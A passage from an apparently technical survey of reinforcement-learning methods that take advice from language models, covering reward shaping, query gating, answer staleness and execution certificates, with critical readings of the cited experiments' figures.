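A potential over states can express "it is good to have the key" but not "turn left here". For the second kind of advice, the designer needs a potential for each pair of state and action:

F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)

where a′ is the agent's next action. This is *potential-based advice*. Repeating the subtraction above shows that the agent now learns Q(s, a) − Φ(s, a). Since Φ differs between actions, it can change their order, and the agent has to add Φ(s, a) back before it compares them.

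In *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues wanted to spare the designer from inventing Φ. The designer could write any advice reward, such as 1 for each step that follows a suggestion, and the system would learn a Φ whose shaping term F reproduced it. They claimed this kept the guarantee for any advice.

*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, which Harutyunyan co-authored, later showed that the claim was wrong. In the loop, if F has to equal the bonus of 1 for arriving in B, the learned potential for "go from A to B" is −5.26, the negative of the total of all future bonuses. The agent learns Q − Φ, so it again values the loop at 5.26, as if the designer had given the bonus directly. Adding Φ back restores the right order of actions, but it also cancels the advice once the agent has learned both quantities.

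The paper's repair, *policy-invariant explicit shaping*, keeps the two quantities apart. The agent learns Q from the task reward alone and Φ from the advice reward alone, and chooses the action with the highest

Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a)

where the weight ξ falls to 0 during training. At ξ = 0.1 the loop's apparent value is 0.53, and at ξ = 0 it has none. Like a decaying blending weight, this lets advice steer the agent early on. The final policy is safe only if the agent goes on exploring for long enough after ξ reaches 0 to correct what the advice made it neglect.

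### Language models that score motorway driving

*Are LLMs The Way Forward?* (Anvar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model's scores as a plain bonus, without potentials. The agent is a DQN that drives a simulated car on a motorway. It observes its speed and the *time to collision* in the left, current and right lanes, and can change lanes, speed up, slow down or do nothing. The simulator rewards speed and penalises crashes.

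During training, Qwen3-14B or Gemma3-12B, two small models that run on a single graphics card, scored each action from 0 to 10. The prompt gave the action, along with the speed and the time to collision in the current lane before and after it. It asked the model to put avoiding collisions first and to favour about 30 metres per second when safe. With R as the simulator's reward and s as the score divided by 10, the researchers tried three formulas:

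- dense: R + s
- averaged: 0.5R + 0.5s
- centred: R + s − 0.5, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1

All three rewards have the same best policy, though the paper presents them as different ways of integrating the advice. The averaged reward is half the dense one. The centred reward runs from −0.5 to 1.5. Rescaling it to run from 0 to 1 means adding 0.5 and dividing by 2, which gives (R + s)/2, the same formula as the averaged reward.

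The next table shows the results after 50,000 training steps, over 100 test episodes each in the environment used for training. Success means finishing without a collision. A speed score of 0 means 20 metres per second or less, and 1 means 30 or more.

| Driver | Success | Lane changes per episode | Speed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN without advice | 79% | 3.61 | 0.64 |
| Qwen driving directly | 72% | 0.03 | 0.26 |
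| Gemma driving directly | 94% | 0 | 0.05 |
| DQN with Qwen's scores, dense | 89% | 1.46 | 0.26 |
| DQN with Qwen's scores, averaged | 57% | 5.11 | 0.73 |
| DQN with Qwen's scores, centred | 79% | 4.52 | 0.60 |
| DQN with Gemma's scores, dense | 91% | 1.55 | 0.22 |
| DQN with Gemma's scores, averaged | 96% | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| DQN with Gemma's scores, centred | 96% | 0.57 | 0.20 |

If the code matches the published formulas, the averaged and centred Qwen agents were trained with the same reward, yet their success rates differ by 22 points. The dense Qwen agent beats the unadvised agent by only 10 points. Anvar and colleagues trained the unadvised agent with one seed and mention no repeated runs for the others, so chance in training could explain most of the differences they attribute to the formulas.

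The results with Gemma are more consistent. All six agents trained on its scores, including those from the shorter runs of 20,000 steps, crashed less and drove more slowly than the unadvised agent with the same amount of training. Gemma was also extremely cautious when it drove directly, so the agents probably learned this caution through the reward and keep it even though they never consult Gemma during deployment.

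The averaged Qwen agent drove faster and crashed more than the unadvised agent. This doesn't fit Anvar and colleagues' conclusion that every approach involving a language model has a conservative bias.

The form of the bonus may have encouraged slow driving. The agent collects the score at every step, so it can earn reward repeatedly by staying in a comfortable state, just as it can by arriving in B. With Anvar and colleagues' discount factor of 0.98, an agent that scores 0.9 at every step instead of 0.6 gains up to 0.3/0.02 = 15 in discounted reward under the dense formula. The models also scored lane changes without seeing the other lanes. When the researchers gave the models information about all three lanes and asked for an action, both chose to slow down in a case where the time to collision was one second in the current lane and four seconds in the right lane.

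Some of the safety gain may come from the simulator. Faster cars overtake a slow one and leave it on an emptier road, with few cars nearby to hit. We can't tell from the experiment whether the same caution would be safe in real traffic, where drivers also approach from behind.

In a better test, the language model would score each situation once, with all lanes in view, and the scores would serve as potentials for shaping the reward. The agent could then no longer earn extra reward by staying in a high-scoring state.

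### Letting the advice term fade

Two papers from February 2026 put the advice into PPO's advantage, A. Nourzad and Joe-Wong (2026), in *Memory-Based Advantage Shaping for LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, store short action sequences suggested by a language model, along with the agent's own best ones. Each step of the agent then receives a utility U, which is high when the step resembles a stored sequence that serves the same subgoal. The learning algorithm uses

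Ã = A + ξU

instead of A. Early in a task with rare rewards, A is close to zero or mostly noise, so U gives the policy a direction. Unlike a reward bonus, U counts only for the current step, so a loop's future bonuses don't build up in the agent's estimate of its return.

A averages zero once the agent predicts its returns accurately, but U stays positive as long as the agent's behaviour resembles its memory. So A becoming more reliable doesn't make U negligible, contrary to the paper's claim. The agent can also learn a worse policy even though the reward is unchanged. Suppose going left is worth 1.0 and going right 0.9, but the memory contains "right" with U = 1. At ξ = 0.25, the update values right at 0.9 + 0.25 = 1.15 and favours it. The policy can recover only when ξ falls below 0.1.

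Their longer paper, *MIRA* (2026), adds the missing schedule:

Ã = ηA + ξU, with η rising to 1 and ξ falling to 0

It also multiplies U by the system's confidence in the stored sequence. Nourzad and Joe-Wong prove that the update approaches ordinary PPO as ξ vanishes. This removes the permanent bias, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will reach the policy PPO alone would have reached, or the best policy. If the advice has already made the agent almost certain to take a poor action, the agent may rarely try the better one.

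They tested MIRA on FrozenLake, a small grid with holes to avoid, and on several grid tasks including DoorKey, using four seeds and OpenAI's o4-mini as the advisor. In FrozenLake, the MIRA agent learned faster than PPO at first and ended level with it, as expected when the added term fades. In DoorKey, trained MIRA agents succeeded in 95% of unseen layouts, compared with 2% for PPO. A hierarchical agent that uses skills prepared with a language model reached 90%. The paper reports a twofold advantage over this agent during training, but most of that advantage had disappeared in this test. The shorter paper gives the same DoorKey figures, so it isn't an independent replication.

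MIRA also needs few queries to the language model. In a version of DoorKey with distracting objects, it made about 30 per run. LLM4Teach, in which a language model supervises the agent throughout training, made more than 500 and reached a similar return. For ordinary DoorKey, the paper reports no significant difference between the two, but with only four seeds, the 95% confidence interval for MIRA's mean return minus LLM4Teach's runs from -0.21 to 0.18. LLM-RS, which used a language model's plans for potential-based shaping, had a higher return than MIRA early in training but levelled off at a lower one. Correct potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, so if LLM-RS applied it correctly, the low plateau reflects how the agent learned, and more training might have raised it.

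MIRA's results can't be attributed to the advantage term alone. In DoorKey, agents reached a final mean return of 0.30 when they received advice only before training, and 0.90 with ten further queries during training. Some answers to those later queries directly lower the probability of discouraged actions, in addition to changing the advantage.

Nourzad and Joe-Wong also replaced o4-mini with Gemini Pro late in training and switched off the filter that rejects low-confidence advice. Learning slowed, but the final return dropped only slightly. By then ξ was small, so this was a mild test of bad advice. Changing the advisor from the start had a larger effect. The agent performed poorly with Gemma 3 27B, whose plans included checking the door after every pickup. The choice of advisor therefore affected the result as well as the speed of learning, so agents did not fully outgrow their advice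 within this training budget.

### A more accurate forecaster with a lower return

An advisor's training can also reward the wrong thing. In *The Losing Winner*, Jang, Kim and Zhang (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to predict whether Bitcoin's price would rise, stay flat or fall the next day. They trained it first on labelled examples, then by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which checked only the answer and its format. The model became significantly more accurate than the untrained version but earned a lower cumulative return in simulated trading.

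The reward ignores the size of each price move. Suppose the price rises by 0.5% on eight days and falls by 5% on two. A model that predicts a rise every day is right 80% of the time, and a trader who follows it loses about 6%. Another model predicts both falls but also wrongly predicts a fall on five other days. It is right only half the time, yet a trader who holds cash on the days it predicts a fall gains about 1.5%.

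Bitcoin's history makes such cases plausible. *An Adaptive Multi-Agent Bitcoin Trading System* (2025) gives the example of May 2021, when the price fell by nearly 30% within a week, and argues that accuracy and profit are only weakly related in this market. In the contest that Protos covered, each of the six models made money on only 25% to 30% of its trades, but two still made a profit overall.

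Jang and colleagues call their result both *reward hacking* and *objective mismatch*. The second term fits better, because reward hacking usually means that a system finds an unintended way to score well, while this model did what it was rewarded for and the reward was for the wrong thing. Yang's features had a similar weakness, since a good ranking of stocks need not produce profitable trades. A lower return on one price history could also be partly bad luck. Comparing the average price move on the days the model got right with the average on the days it got wrong would show whether leaving the size of price moves out of the reward caused the loss.

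A designer can train the forecaster on accuracy and pass its forecast to a trading agent that learns from profit after costs. Rewarding the forecaster itself for profit after costs would slow its learning, because daily profit is noisy and accuracy gives a clearer signal. The forecast needs to include the expected size of the move, because "rising" alone could mean a gain of 0.08% or 8%.

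## Deciding when to ask and how long an answer stays valid

An agent can lose money even when a forecast correctly predicts the size of a price move, if it acts on the wrong day. Timing can go wrong in three ways. The agent may ask in a state where no answer would improve its choice. The answer may arrive after the situation has changed. Or the agent may reuse an old answer that no longer fits, for example by going back for a key it already holds.

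### A news signal that takes days to work

*When Valid Signals Fail* includes a sentiment feature, a score from −1 to 1 for the direction in which the day's news should move a stock. The information coefficient between this score and returns was near zero at a one-day horizon, peaked at 3 to 10 days and had decayed by 20 days. Yang's explanation is that free news feeds are slow, so faster traders have already moved the price by the time the language model reads the headline, and only a slower drift remains.

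If the curve is right, an agent that trades daily has two problems. The next day's reward carries almost no information about whether the advice was good. The agent also sees only the current day's score, so the news has left its observation by the time the effect is strongest. It can still benefit if it learns to hold the stock, and adding the scores of the last ten days to the observation would make this easier to learn. A monthly strategy like the one Darmanin's agent received would instead outlast the signal.

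The curve is more useful as an illustration than as a source of exact values. At five days, inside the supposed peak, the average correlation was only 0.016, about one standard error from zero over 117 days of overlapping forecasts. The model was also prompted to predict the price's direction over the next one to five days, not at day 20. But the test takes few resources, and any designer can run it before choosing how long an agent should act on a piece of advice.

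### Answers that arrive late

Grid worlds hide the cost of a slow advisor, because nothing moves until the agent acts. On a road or in a factory, the world carries on. *Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) converts the waiting time into control steps. If an answer takes t seconds and the agent acts f times a second, the delay is about

d = ⌊t × f⌋ + 1

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. At ten actions a second, an answer that takes 0.6 seconds is 7 steps old when the agent uses it, and one that takes 19 seconds is 191 steps old.

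Pan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The World Won't Wait*, measured how such delays affect performance in six simple video games, including Snake, Tetris and Mario. The language models in the study play the games directly instead of advising a policy, but delays affect them in the same way. The models played the same tasks with the game paused during each answer and with the game running, and received progress scores from 0 to 100. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol took about 19 seconds per answer, while Jev, a fast model that scores a list of allowed actions, took about half a second. GPT-6.1-sol did better than Jev in five of the six games when they were paused, but when they kept running it averaged 1.51 and Jev averaged 13.51. GPT-6.1-sol's Snake score of 0.12 corresponds to one piece of food in ten games.

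Even a short delay can turn a good move into a fatal one. In one Snake game, the snake moved every 667 milliseconds and the model took 824 to answer. Turning left was safe when the model saw the board, but by the time the command took effect, the snake had moved down, and the turn ran it into a deadly decoy.

Speed alone didn't determine the score, though. The best average, 16.62, came from a 27-billion-parameter model that took 0.82 seconds per answer, while a 4-billion-parameter model from the same family took 0.28 seconds and averaged 12.22. Delay may also matter less when an advisor returns a short plan instead of only the next action. In the game where it had to time a bird's wing flaps, Jev did no worse with the clock running, possibly because each answer scheduled several flaps.

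Pan and colleagues also tried using the slow model only between games. GPT-6.1-sol studied Jev's failures and wrote instructions for it, and after two rounds Jev's average rose from 13.51 to 24.19. Instructions based on recorded failures alone did not improve the average (13.08 after one round). It rose to 19.35 after the first round only when GPT-6.1-sol could also try out corrections in paused games and Jev could try out draft instructions.

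Robotics researchers face the same delay with large control models. Robots often repeat their last action until the next one is ready, but *RT-HCP* (2025) notes that this can degrade performance when the surroundings are changing. *Learning to Act While Waiting* (2026) instead lets a small reinforcement-learning policy act while the large model computes. This policy did better when it saw both the states and the actions since the large model's last observation, and better still when that information was more recent. *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap* (2026) notes that policies trained without delay can degrade severely under a realistic one, so other researchers have begun to add delays during training.

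A late answer can still be useful for learning. *Found-RL* (2026), a system for simulated driving, stores each suggestion with the state it was meant for and a flag that shows whether a suggestion exists. The agent can learn from the pair later without applying the old suggestion to its current state.

### Five kinds of query gate

A *query gate* is the rule that decides whether to ask the advisor in a given state.

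| Gate | The agent asks when | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | a set number of steps has passed | it ignores the state |
| Policy entropy | its action probabilities are spread out | two equally good actions look like uncertainty |
| Value uncertainty | several value estimates disagree | the disagreement may not affect the choice |
| Learned asking | a trained rule expects asking to pay | the rule is untrained early on, when advice helps most |
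| Predicted value of advice | the expected gain exceeds the price of a call | the gain depends on the agent's own value estimates |

Jain and Grossmann's hints came on a fixed schedule, every five or ten steps. *Teaching RL Agents to Act Better* (2025) also queries at set intervals, sending a batch of recent steps to a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text. An agent can instead learn when to ask by treating a query as one more action and finding out from reward when it is worthwhile. In *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating for Cost-Aware Language-Model Guidance in Reinforcement Learning*, Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan (2026) cite When2Ask (2023) as a method that learns when to request a language model's guidance. Their own gate predicts the value of advice.

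They argue that uncertainty alone is a poor reason to ask. Suppose, for example, that an agent has two equally plausible estimates of each action's value.

| State | Toggle | Turn left | Value of a perfect answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 or 0.1 | 0.7 or −0.1 | 0 |
| B | 0.6 or 0.5 | 0.4 or 0.6 | 0.05 |

In state A the estimates differ by 0.8, but toggle is the better action under both, so no answer can improve the choice. In state B the estimates are much closer. Toggle has the higher average, 0.55, but turning left is better if the second estimate is correct. Advice that always identified the correct estimate would raise the agent's expected value to 0.60. A gate that queries the advisor where the estimates disagree most would direct its calls to state A.

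Shihab and colleagues compared several gates in a pilot on a 9 × 9 grid, with a simulated advisor, five seeds and at most 90 calls.

| Gate | Return | Calls |
|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0.18 | 0 |
| Ask at every step | −0.48 | 90 |
| Random steps | −0.48 | 60 |
| Fixed schedule | 0.19 | 90 |
| Unfamiliar states | 0.85 | 90 |
| Value uncertainty | 0.85 | 65 |
| Predicted value of advice | 0.85 | 52 |

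The averages match what you would get if every run either solved the task, scoring about 0.85, or failed, scoring about −0.81. If so, the agent that never asked solved the task with three of five seeds and the best gates solved it with all five, so the whole difference comes from two seeds. Shihab and colleagues rightly draw no conclusions about its significance.

### Asking when the policy is undecided

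In *Guiding Reinforcement Learning with Selective Vision-Language Model Supervision*, Merler, Bonetta and Magnini (2025) use policy entropy to decide when a PPO agent follows advice. The agent computes the normalised entropy of its action probabilities. If this exceeds a threshold, and a random draw also allows it, the agent takes the action a vision-language model suggests. The system stores each answer and reuses it whenever the agent returns to the same state. The random draw gives the agent some chance to try another action when the stored answer is bad.

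They tested it on one fixed 8 × 8 map of FrozenLake, with the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 as the advisor. Gemma never solved the map by itself, but all five agents it guided did, while some unguided agents stayed near zero. Guidance added only about five minutes to 85 minutes of training, and calls to Gemma stopped after about 18,000 steps.

Merler and colleagues take the end of the calls as a sign that the agent had learned to act confidently, but the store of answers could also explain it. By then the store covered about 120 states, and reusing a stored answer doesn't count as a call, so the agent may have kept following old advice after the calls stopped. Counting the steps on which it took an advised action, whether new or stored, would show whether it did.

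*Selective Agent Guidance via Entropy* (Bonetta, Merler and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, is a harder test. It uses a larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, generates a new FrozenLake map for every episode, and evaluates the agents without help on unseen layouts. The system also trains the policy to imitate the advised actions directly. The table shows four of the seven tasks, with three seeds each. In CardMaze, the agent must match the suits of playing cards five times in a row. In LavaGap, it must cross a room through a gap in a strip of lava, and in EZPoints, it must combine two cards into a sum of 12.

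| Task | PPO | Advisor alone | Gated advice | Gated advice, no imitation | Steps with a call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CardMaze | 0.007 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 13.3% |
| FrozenLake | 0.000 | 0.117 | 0.103 | 0.000 | 1.7% |
| LavaGap | 0.945 | 0.083 | 0.688 | 0.000 | 2.0% |
| EZPoints (maximum 10) | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | −2.410 | 1.2% |

CardMaze is the best case for the gate, since the trained agent succeeds where both PPO and the advisor fail. In LavaGap, PPO already does well alone, and advice makes it worse. The agent made the fewest calls to the advisor in EZPoints, but it learned nothing useful there. A falling number of calls shows only that the policy has become more certain, which, as Bonetta and colleagues note, doesn't mean it performs well. If the policy copies a wrong suggestion, its entropy falls and it stops asking in the states where it has learned the mistake.

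The agents trained without imitation collapsed, even with a perfect rule-based advisor. Bonetta and colleagues liken this variant to the 2025 system, but the two may update the policy differently. The 2025 system treats advised actions as the policy's own in the PPO update, whereas the new system leaves them out. An untrained policy has high entropy everywhere, so it follows advice at almost every step. If the variant also leaves those steps out, the policy has almost nothing to learn from. The collapse therefore doesn't prove that the older method would fail on new maps.

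The threshold also needs tuning for each task. In CardMaze, values from about 0.05 to 0.45 worked, while the researchers used 0.75 for the other three tasks in the table. With four actions, a threshold of 0.75 stops the queries once the most likely action has a probability of about 65%, and a threshold of 0.25 stops them at about 93%, assuming the other three actions are equally likely.

### Predicting what an answer is worth

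Shihab and colleagues' gate has to estimate the value of an answer before paying for it. At each step it works as follows.

1. Find the *fallback*, which is the action the agent would take without asking. This can be a stored answer if one is still acceptable.
2. Predict the probability of each possible reply, including one that the program can't read. The predictor learns from the replies to earlier calls.
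3. Work out what the agent would do after each reply. It follows a suggestion only if the action passes a separate safety check (the execution certificate) and its estimated value is at least that of the fallback.
4. Average the values of these decisions, weighted by the probability of each reply, and subtract the value of the fallback. The result is the predicted gain, Δ̂.
5. Subtract a safety margin β for errors in the estimate, and ask if

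Δ̂ − β ≥ c

where c is the price of a call in units of reward. The agent must also have calls left in its budget.

Suppose the fallback is "turn left", with an estimated value of 0.40. The gate predicts a 50% chance of the reply "toggle", which the agent values at 0.55, a 30% chance of "move forward", valued at 0.35, and a 20% chance of an unreadable reply. If "toggle" passes the safety check, the agent would follow it, but would turn left after either of the other replies. Asking is worth 0.5 × 0.55 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.475, a gain of 0.075. The agent asks if the margin is 0.002 and the penalty for asking is 0.005, which are close to the values in the experiments, but not if the penalty is 0.08.

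Shihab and colleagues prove that if the margin, β, covers every error in the estimate, the gate never makes a call that isn't worthwhile. The margin that satisfied their proof was about 2.14, more than any answer in these tasks could be worth, so an agent that used it never asked. The version that worked uses a margin of about 0.002, fitted to measured errors. In tests on separate data, this smaller margin covered 97% of errors overall, but only about 47% in the states that matter, where the predicted gain was positive.

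The gate also assigns no value to advice that would correct a wrong estimate of an action's value, which may be the most useful kind. The language model's reply only proposes an action and leaves the agent's estimates unchanged, so if the fallback is already the action with the highest estimate, no immediate reply can produce a gain. Gains appear mainly when the fallback is something else, such as a random exploratory move. In the BabyAI experiments, the share of random moves fell from 100% to 5% over the first 70% of training, so if the fallback includes them, the gate will mostly ask early in training.

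A reply could instead change the agent's beliefs about the task. Shihab and colleagues tried this in an artificial task where they knew exactly how the replies depended on the truth, which no one knows for a real language model. The average return was 0.46 without queries, 0.57 when replies only proposed actions and 0.62 when they also updated the agent's beliefs.

### Seventy-five calls in BabyAI

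The main experiment used two BabyAI tasks, GoToObj and GoToLocal, in which the agent must walk to an object. The advisors were Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Each of 20 seeds ran for 60 episodes of at most 64 steps, with up to 60 calls per episode. The table gives average returns. Its call counts are totals for GoToObj with the smaller advisor.

| Gate | GoToObj, 1.5B | Calls | GoToObj, 7B | GoToLocal, 1.5B |
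|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0.093 | 0 | 0.093 | 0.124 |
| Ask at every step | 0.056 | 3,408 | 0.057 | 0.054 |
| Value uncertainty | 0.087 | 557 | 0.086 | 0.111 |
| Predicted value, no margin | 0.117 | 139 | 0.119 | 0.107 |
| Predicted value with margin | 0.122 | 75 | 0.123 | 0.116 |
| Early steps, same number of calls | 0.117 | 75 | 0.120 | 0.099 |
| Random steps, about as many calls | 0.098 | 69 | 0.101 | 0.119 |

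On GoToObj, the gate with the margin beat never asking by 0.029, with a 95% interval of ±0.016, and made 98% fewer calls than asking at every step. Asking at every step did harm because the advisors often chose badly and overruled a policy that was improving. On GoToLocal, the gate brought no gain but still made 59 calls, so it failed to detect that the advice was useless there.

In the most informative comparison, spending the same 75 calls at the start of training gave almost the same return as using the gate, and the difference of 0.005 was well within the error of ±0.016. The gate beat random timing with the smaller advisor. In a repeat with exactly equal numbers of calls, it beat random timing only with the smaller advisor on GoToObj, and it never reliably beat the early schedule. As Shihab and colleagues acknowledge, the benefit came from making a modest number of calls early on, and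 the experiment gives no evidence that the gate picks better moments than a simple timetable.

All these agents were still early in training. Sixty episodes are at most 3,840 steps, while Jain and Grossmann's unaided PPO agent needed 1.08 million to succeed half the time in GoToObj. The larger advisor also gave no better results than the smaller one. Since the agent follows only suggestions it already values at least as highly as its fallback, some of the gain may come from replacing random moves rather than from the language model's knowledge. Replacing the advisor's replies with random actions, under the same rule for following them, would test this.

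Shihab and colleagues also extended GoToObj to 500 episodes and report that the gain faded until it was no longer significant. But the gated agent's lead didn't clearly decline in their figures, which put it at 0.015 at episode 60, 0.023 at episode 120 and 0.016 (±0.022) at episode 500. The longer run also doesn't establish how long the original gain would have lasted, because it spread the random moves over more episodes. At episode 60, 84% of moves were still random, compared with 5% in the main experiment.

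Changing the penalty per call lets a designer control how often the gate asks for advice. On GoToObj, calls per episode fell from 4.16 with no penalty to 1.45 at a penalty of 0.005 and 0 at 0.05. In an earlier experiment with a simpler version of the gate, raising the penalty reduced its calls to zero, while an uncertainty gate made 57 calls per episode at every penalty. But a fixed schedule is easier to build than a response predictor, so a designer should first try a fixed number of early calls and adopt a predictive gate only if it does better with the same number of calls.

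### How long to keep an answer

Reusing an answer spreads its cost over several decisions. Shihab and colleagues give a formula for a situation that keeps recurring:

value of a query ≥ η × m × (g − ε) − c

where η is the probability that the answer is good, m is the number of times the agent uses it, g is the loss from the agent's usual choice, ε is the largest loss from following a good answer, and c is the price. With η = 0.6, g = 0.05, ε = 0.01 and c = 0.10, a single use is worth at least −0.076, so the formula gives no reason to ask. Ten uses are worth at least 0.14. The formula assumes that the agent rejects bad answers at no cost and that its actions don't change how often the situation recurs. If it stores a bad answer and keeps following it, the loss grows with every use.

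Suppose each step has a 5% chance of a change that makes the answer wrong. The chance that the answer is still right after m steps is 0.95ᵐ, which is 74% after 6 steps and 36% after 20. If the agent acts ten times a second, an answer that takes 0.6 seconds, about what a call took in the BabyAI experiments, arrives 6 steps late and is already wrong 26% of the time. The age of an answer should therefore count from the observation the advisor saw, not from when the reply arrived.

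There is little evidence on when to discard stored answers. In a pilot, Shihab and colleagues moved the goal halfway through training. Agents that stored nothing took 92 episodes to recover, those that discarded answers after a set time took 108, and those that discarded an answer once it failed the safety check took 150. The agents had nearly used up their language-model calls before the goal moved, and averaged only 1.0 to 1.6 afterwards. Their average return before the move was −0.81, which in the other pilot matches a failed run, so they may have had no good performance to recover. Shihab and colleagues treat the result as inconclusive.

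In a grid, the designer can avoid much of the problem of outdated advice by storing each answer with the facts it depends on. "Go to the key" depends on the key's position and on the agent's hands being empty, so the system should delete that answer once the agent picks up the key. A plan can expire one part at a time, as the agent completes each subgoal. Where the agent can't observe every relevant change, as in a market, the answer also needs a maximum age. The designer can set this by measuring how well past advice predicted outcomes after one, five and twenty steps.

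## Deciding whether to carry out advice the policy disagrees with

Even up-to-date advice can be wrong, so when it names a different action from the policy's, the system needs an *execution rule* to decide which action the agent takes. The obvious rules rely on numbers that are unreliable early in training. Suppose that after 20 episodes of DoorKey, the advisor recommends "toggle" with 95% confidence, while the agent's value estimates are 0.02 for toggling and 0.05 for turning left. A rule that follows all advice above 90% confidence would make the agent toggle, while a rule that picks the action with the higher estimated value would make it turn left. But the advisor may report 95% confidence whether it is right or wrong, and the agent's estimates still depend mostly on their random initial values because it has hardly ever reached the goal.

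The agent can therefore follow the advice when the policy is right, or the policy when the advice is right. Under the entropy-weighted mixture, a confident advisor can keep sending an agent into a wall after the policy has learned to avoid it. Darmanin's trading agent made the opposite mistake when it held Apple stock through a fall that the language model had predicted.

### A test based on value bounds

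The *execution certificate*, the safety check that Shihab and colleagues apply to each answer, relies on an ensemble, a group of value estimators trained side by side, which gives each action a range of plausible values. The range is wider where the estimators disagree. The agent may carry out an advised action a only if

L(s, a) ≥ max_b U(s, b) − ε

where L and U are the lower and upper ends of the range, the maximum is over all actions b, and ε is a tolerance. If every range contains the true value, the best action is worth at most the highest upper bound, and the advised action is worth at least its own lower bound. An action that passes is therefore at most ε worse than the best one.

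If the tolerance is 0.10 and the highest upper bound on any action's value is 0.71, the advised action needs a lower bound of at least 0.61, so an action with a range of 0.62 to 0.70 passes. If the highest upper bound is 0.95, the required lower bound rises to 0.85. An action with a range of 0.40 to 0.95 then fails, though it may still be the best one available, since its true value could be 0.93.

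The advised action's own upper bound counts towards the maximum, so an action can pass only if its range is no wider than ε. The agent therefore needs a fairly precise estimate of an action's value before it can accept advice to take it. Early in training, few of its estimates are that precise, and it is most likely to reject advice about unfamiliar actions, where a language model could help most.

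The rule also requires the agent's value estimate for the advised action to be at least as high as its estimate for the fallback action. This protects a good policy from bad advice, but it means that an advisor can rarely correct a policy that is confidently wrong.

Comparing values is still better than looking at uncertainty alone, because an agent can be quite certain that an action is bad. In a controlled task with a simulated advisor, Shihab and colleagues replaced the certificate for stored answers with a rule that accepted any action whose value the agent had estimated precisely. The agent then accepted every wrong answer, compared with 18% of them under the certificate.

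The guarantee also requires all the ranges to be correct at once, in every state the agent visits. Estimators that learn from the same few episodes can produce nearly the same wrong value, and the range is then narrow but wrong, which makes the certificate worthless. Shihab and colleagues acknowledge that their ensemble only approximates valid bounds.

### Fewer errors and a lower return

To test the certificate, they replaced half of the language model's valid replies in the two BabyAI tasks with plausible wrong actions. They ran eight seeds and compared agents that used the same query gate, with and without the certificate. Without it, the agent carried out every reply. With it, the agent carried out about 47% of the corrupted replies and 65% of the correct ones. For 100 replies, that gives:

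| | Carried out | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 50 correct replies | 32.5 | 17.5 |
| 50 corrupted replies | 23.5 | 26.5 |

The certificate cut the number of wrong actions by more than half, but the share of correct replies among those the agent carried out rose only from 50% to 58%.

Switching the certificate off raised the return by 0.022 (±0.022) in GoToObj and 0.026 (±0.015) in GoToLocal. The gains are small, and the interval for GoToObj reaches zero, but they show how screening can reduce errors and still lower the return. Let G be the average gain from carrying out a correct reply instead of the fallback, and B the average loss from carrying out a wrong one. Screening 100 replies avoids a loss of 26.5B and gives up a gain of 17.5G, so it raises the return only if B is more than about 0.66 times G.

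In these tasks B was probably small. An agent early in training often moves at random, so replacing a random move with a wrong suggestion does little harm, while a correct suggestion takes it towards the object. In a car, where a wrong action could cause a crash, B might be a hundred times G, and the same weak filter would be well worth using.

The quality of the advisor matters too. With p as the share of replies that are right, and h and f as the shares of right and wrong replies that the agent carries out, screening pays if

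(1 − p)(1 − f)B > p(1 − h)G

If 90% of the replies had been right and the certificate had accepted the same shares, B would have had to be about six times G. A filter that helps with a poor advisor can therefore do more harm than good with a better one.

Changing the tolerance did not improve the return by more than chance could explain. In a sweep on GoToObj with ten seeds and half the replies corrupted, the agent carried out none of the corrupted replies at a tolerance of 0.10, 47% at 0.25 and 72% at 0.50. These figures are noisy, since when only a quarter of the replies were corrupted, the share at 0.10 was 50%. At 0.05 no advised action could pass, so the query gate stopped sending queries.

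The tolerances that let a useful amount of advice through also gave a weak guarantee. With a tolerance of 0.25, each advised step may lose up to 0.25, so four such steps could lose 1, the maximum total reward for an episode.

Bounding the loss over a whole run also requires assuming that the fallback policy still learns well from experience that the advice has influenced. In a small chain-shaped task, Shihab and colleagues found that the fallback's total loss over time T grew roughly as T^0.72 when the fallback learned alone and as T^0.98 when advice intervened. An exponent of 1 would mean that the loss per step never falls. The inequality behind their theorem held in all 20 runs, but it is of little use if the fallback hardly improves.

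### Guarantees for untrusted advice

Computer scientists have studied a more general version of this problem, in which an algorithm receives predictions that may be excellent or useless. They want the algorithm to have *consistency*, meaning near-optimal results when the predictions are good, and *robustness*, meaning a bounded loss when the predictions are bad.

Golowich and Moitra (2021), in *Can Q-Learning be Improved with Advice?*, consider an agent that receives a predicted value for every action in every state before it starts learning. They measure its *regret*, the reward it loses over T steps compared with an agent that acts optimally from the start. With S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, the best comparable guarantee without advice grows roughly as √(H⁵SAT). With suitable predictions it becomes

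√(H⁵ × |F| × T)

where |F| is the number of combinations of state, action and step at which the predictions are misleadingly high. These are predictions above the value of the best action, or equal to it for an inferior action. If a task has 1,000 states and five actions, and only 50 combinations are misleading, this bound is a tenth of the original.

Suitable predictions must never underestimate the best action, because an agent that trusts them may never try that action and discover the error. Suppose a task has one state and two actions, where going right is worth 0.8 and going left 0.6, and the advisor predicts 0.3 for right and 0.6 for left. The agent goes left, receives the 0.6 it expected, and has no reason to try going right, so it loses 0.2 on every step. The agent can discover an overestimate by acting on it. If the advisor had instead predicted 0.9 for left, the agent would have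 gone left, received only 0.6, and corrected the prediction.

For this simple case, their algorithm handles both errors as follows.

1. For a fraction λ of all steps, ignore the predictions and choose the action with the highest upper bound on its value.
2. After that, compare each prediction with the range that experience supports. Raise it to the lower bound if it is below the range, and reduce it to the upper bound if it is above.
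3. Take the action with the highest adjusted prediction, and keep updating the ranges.

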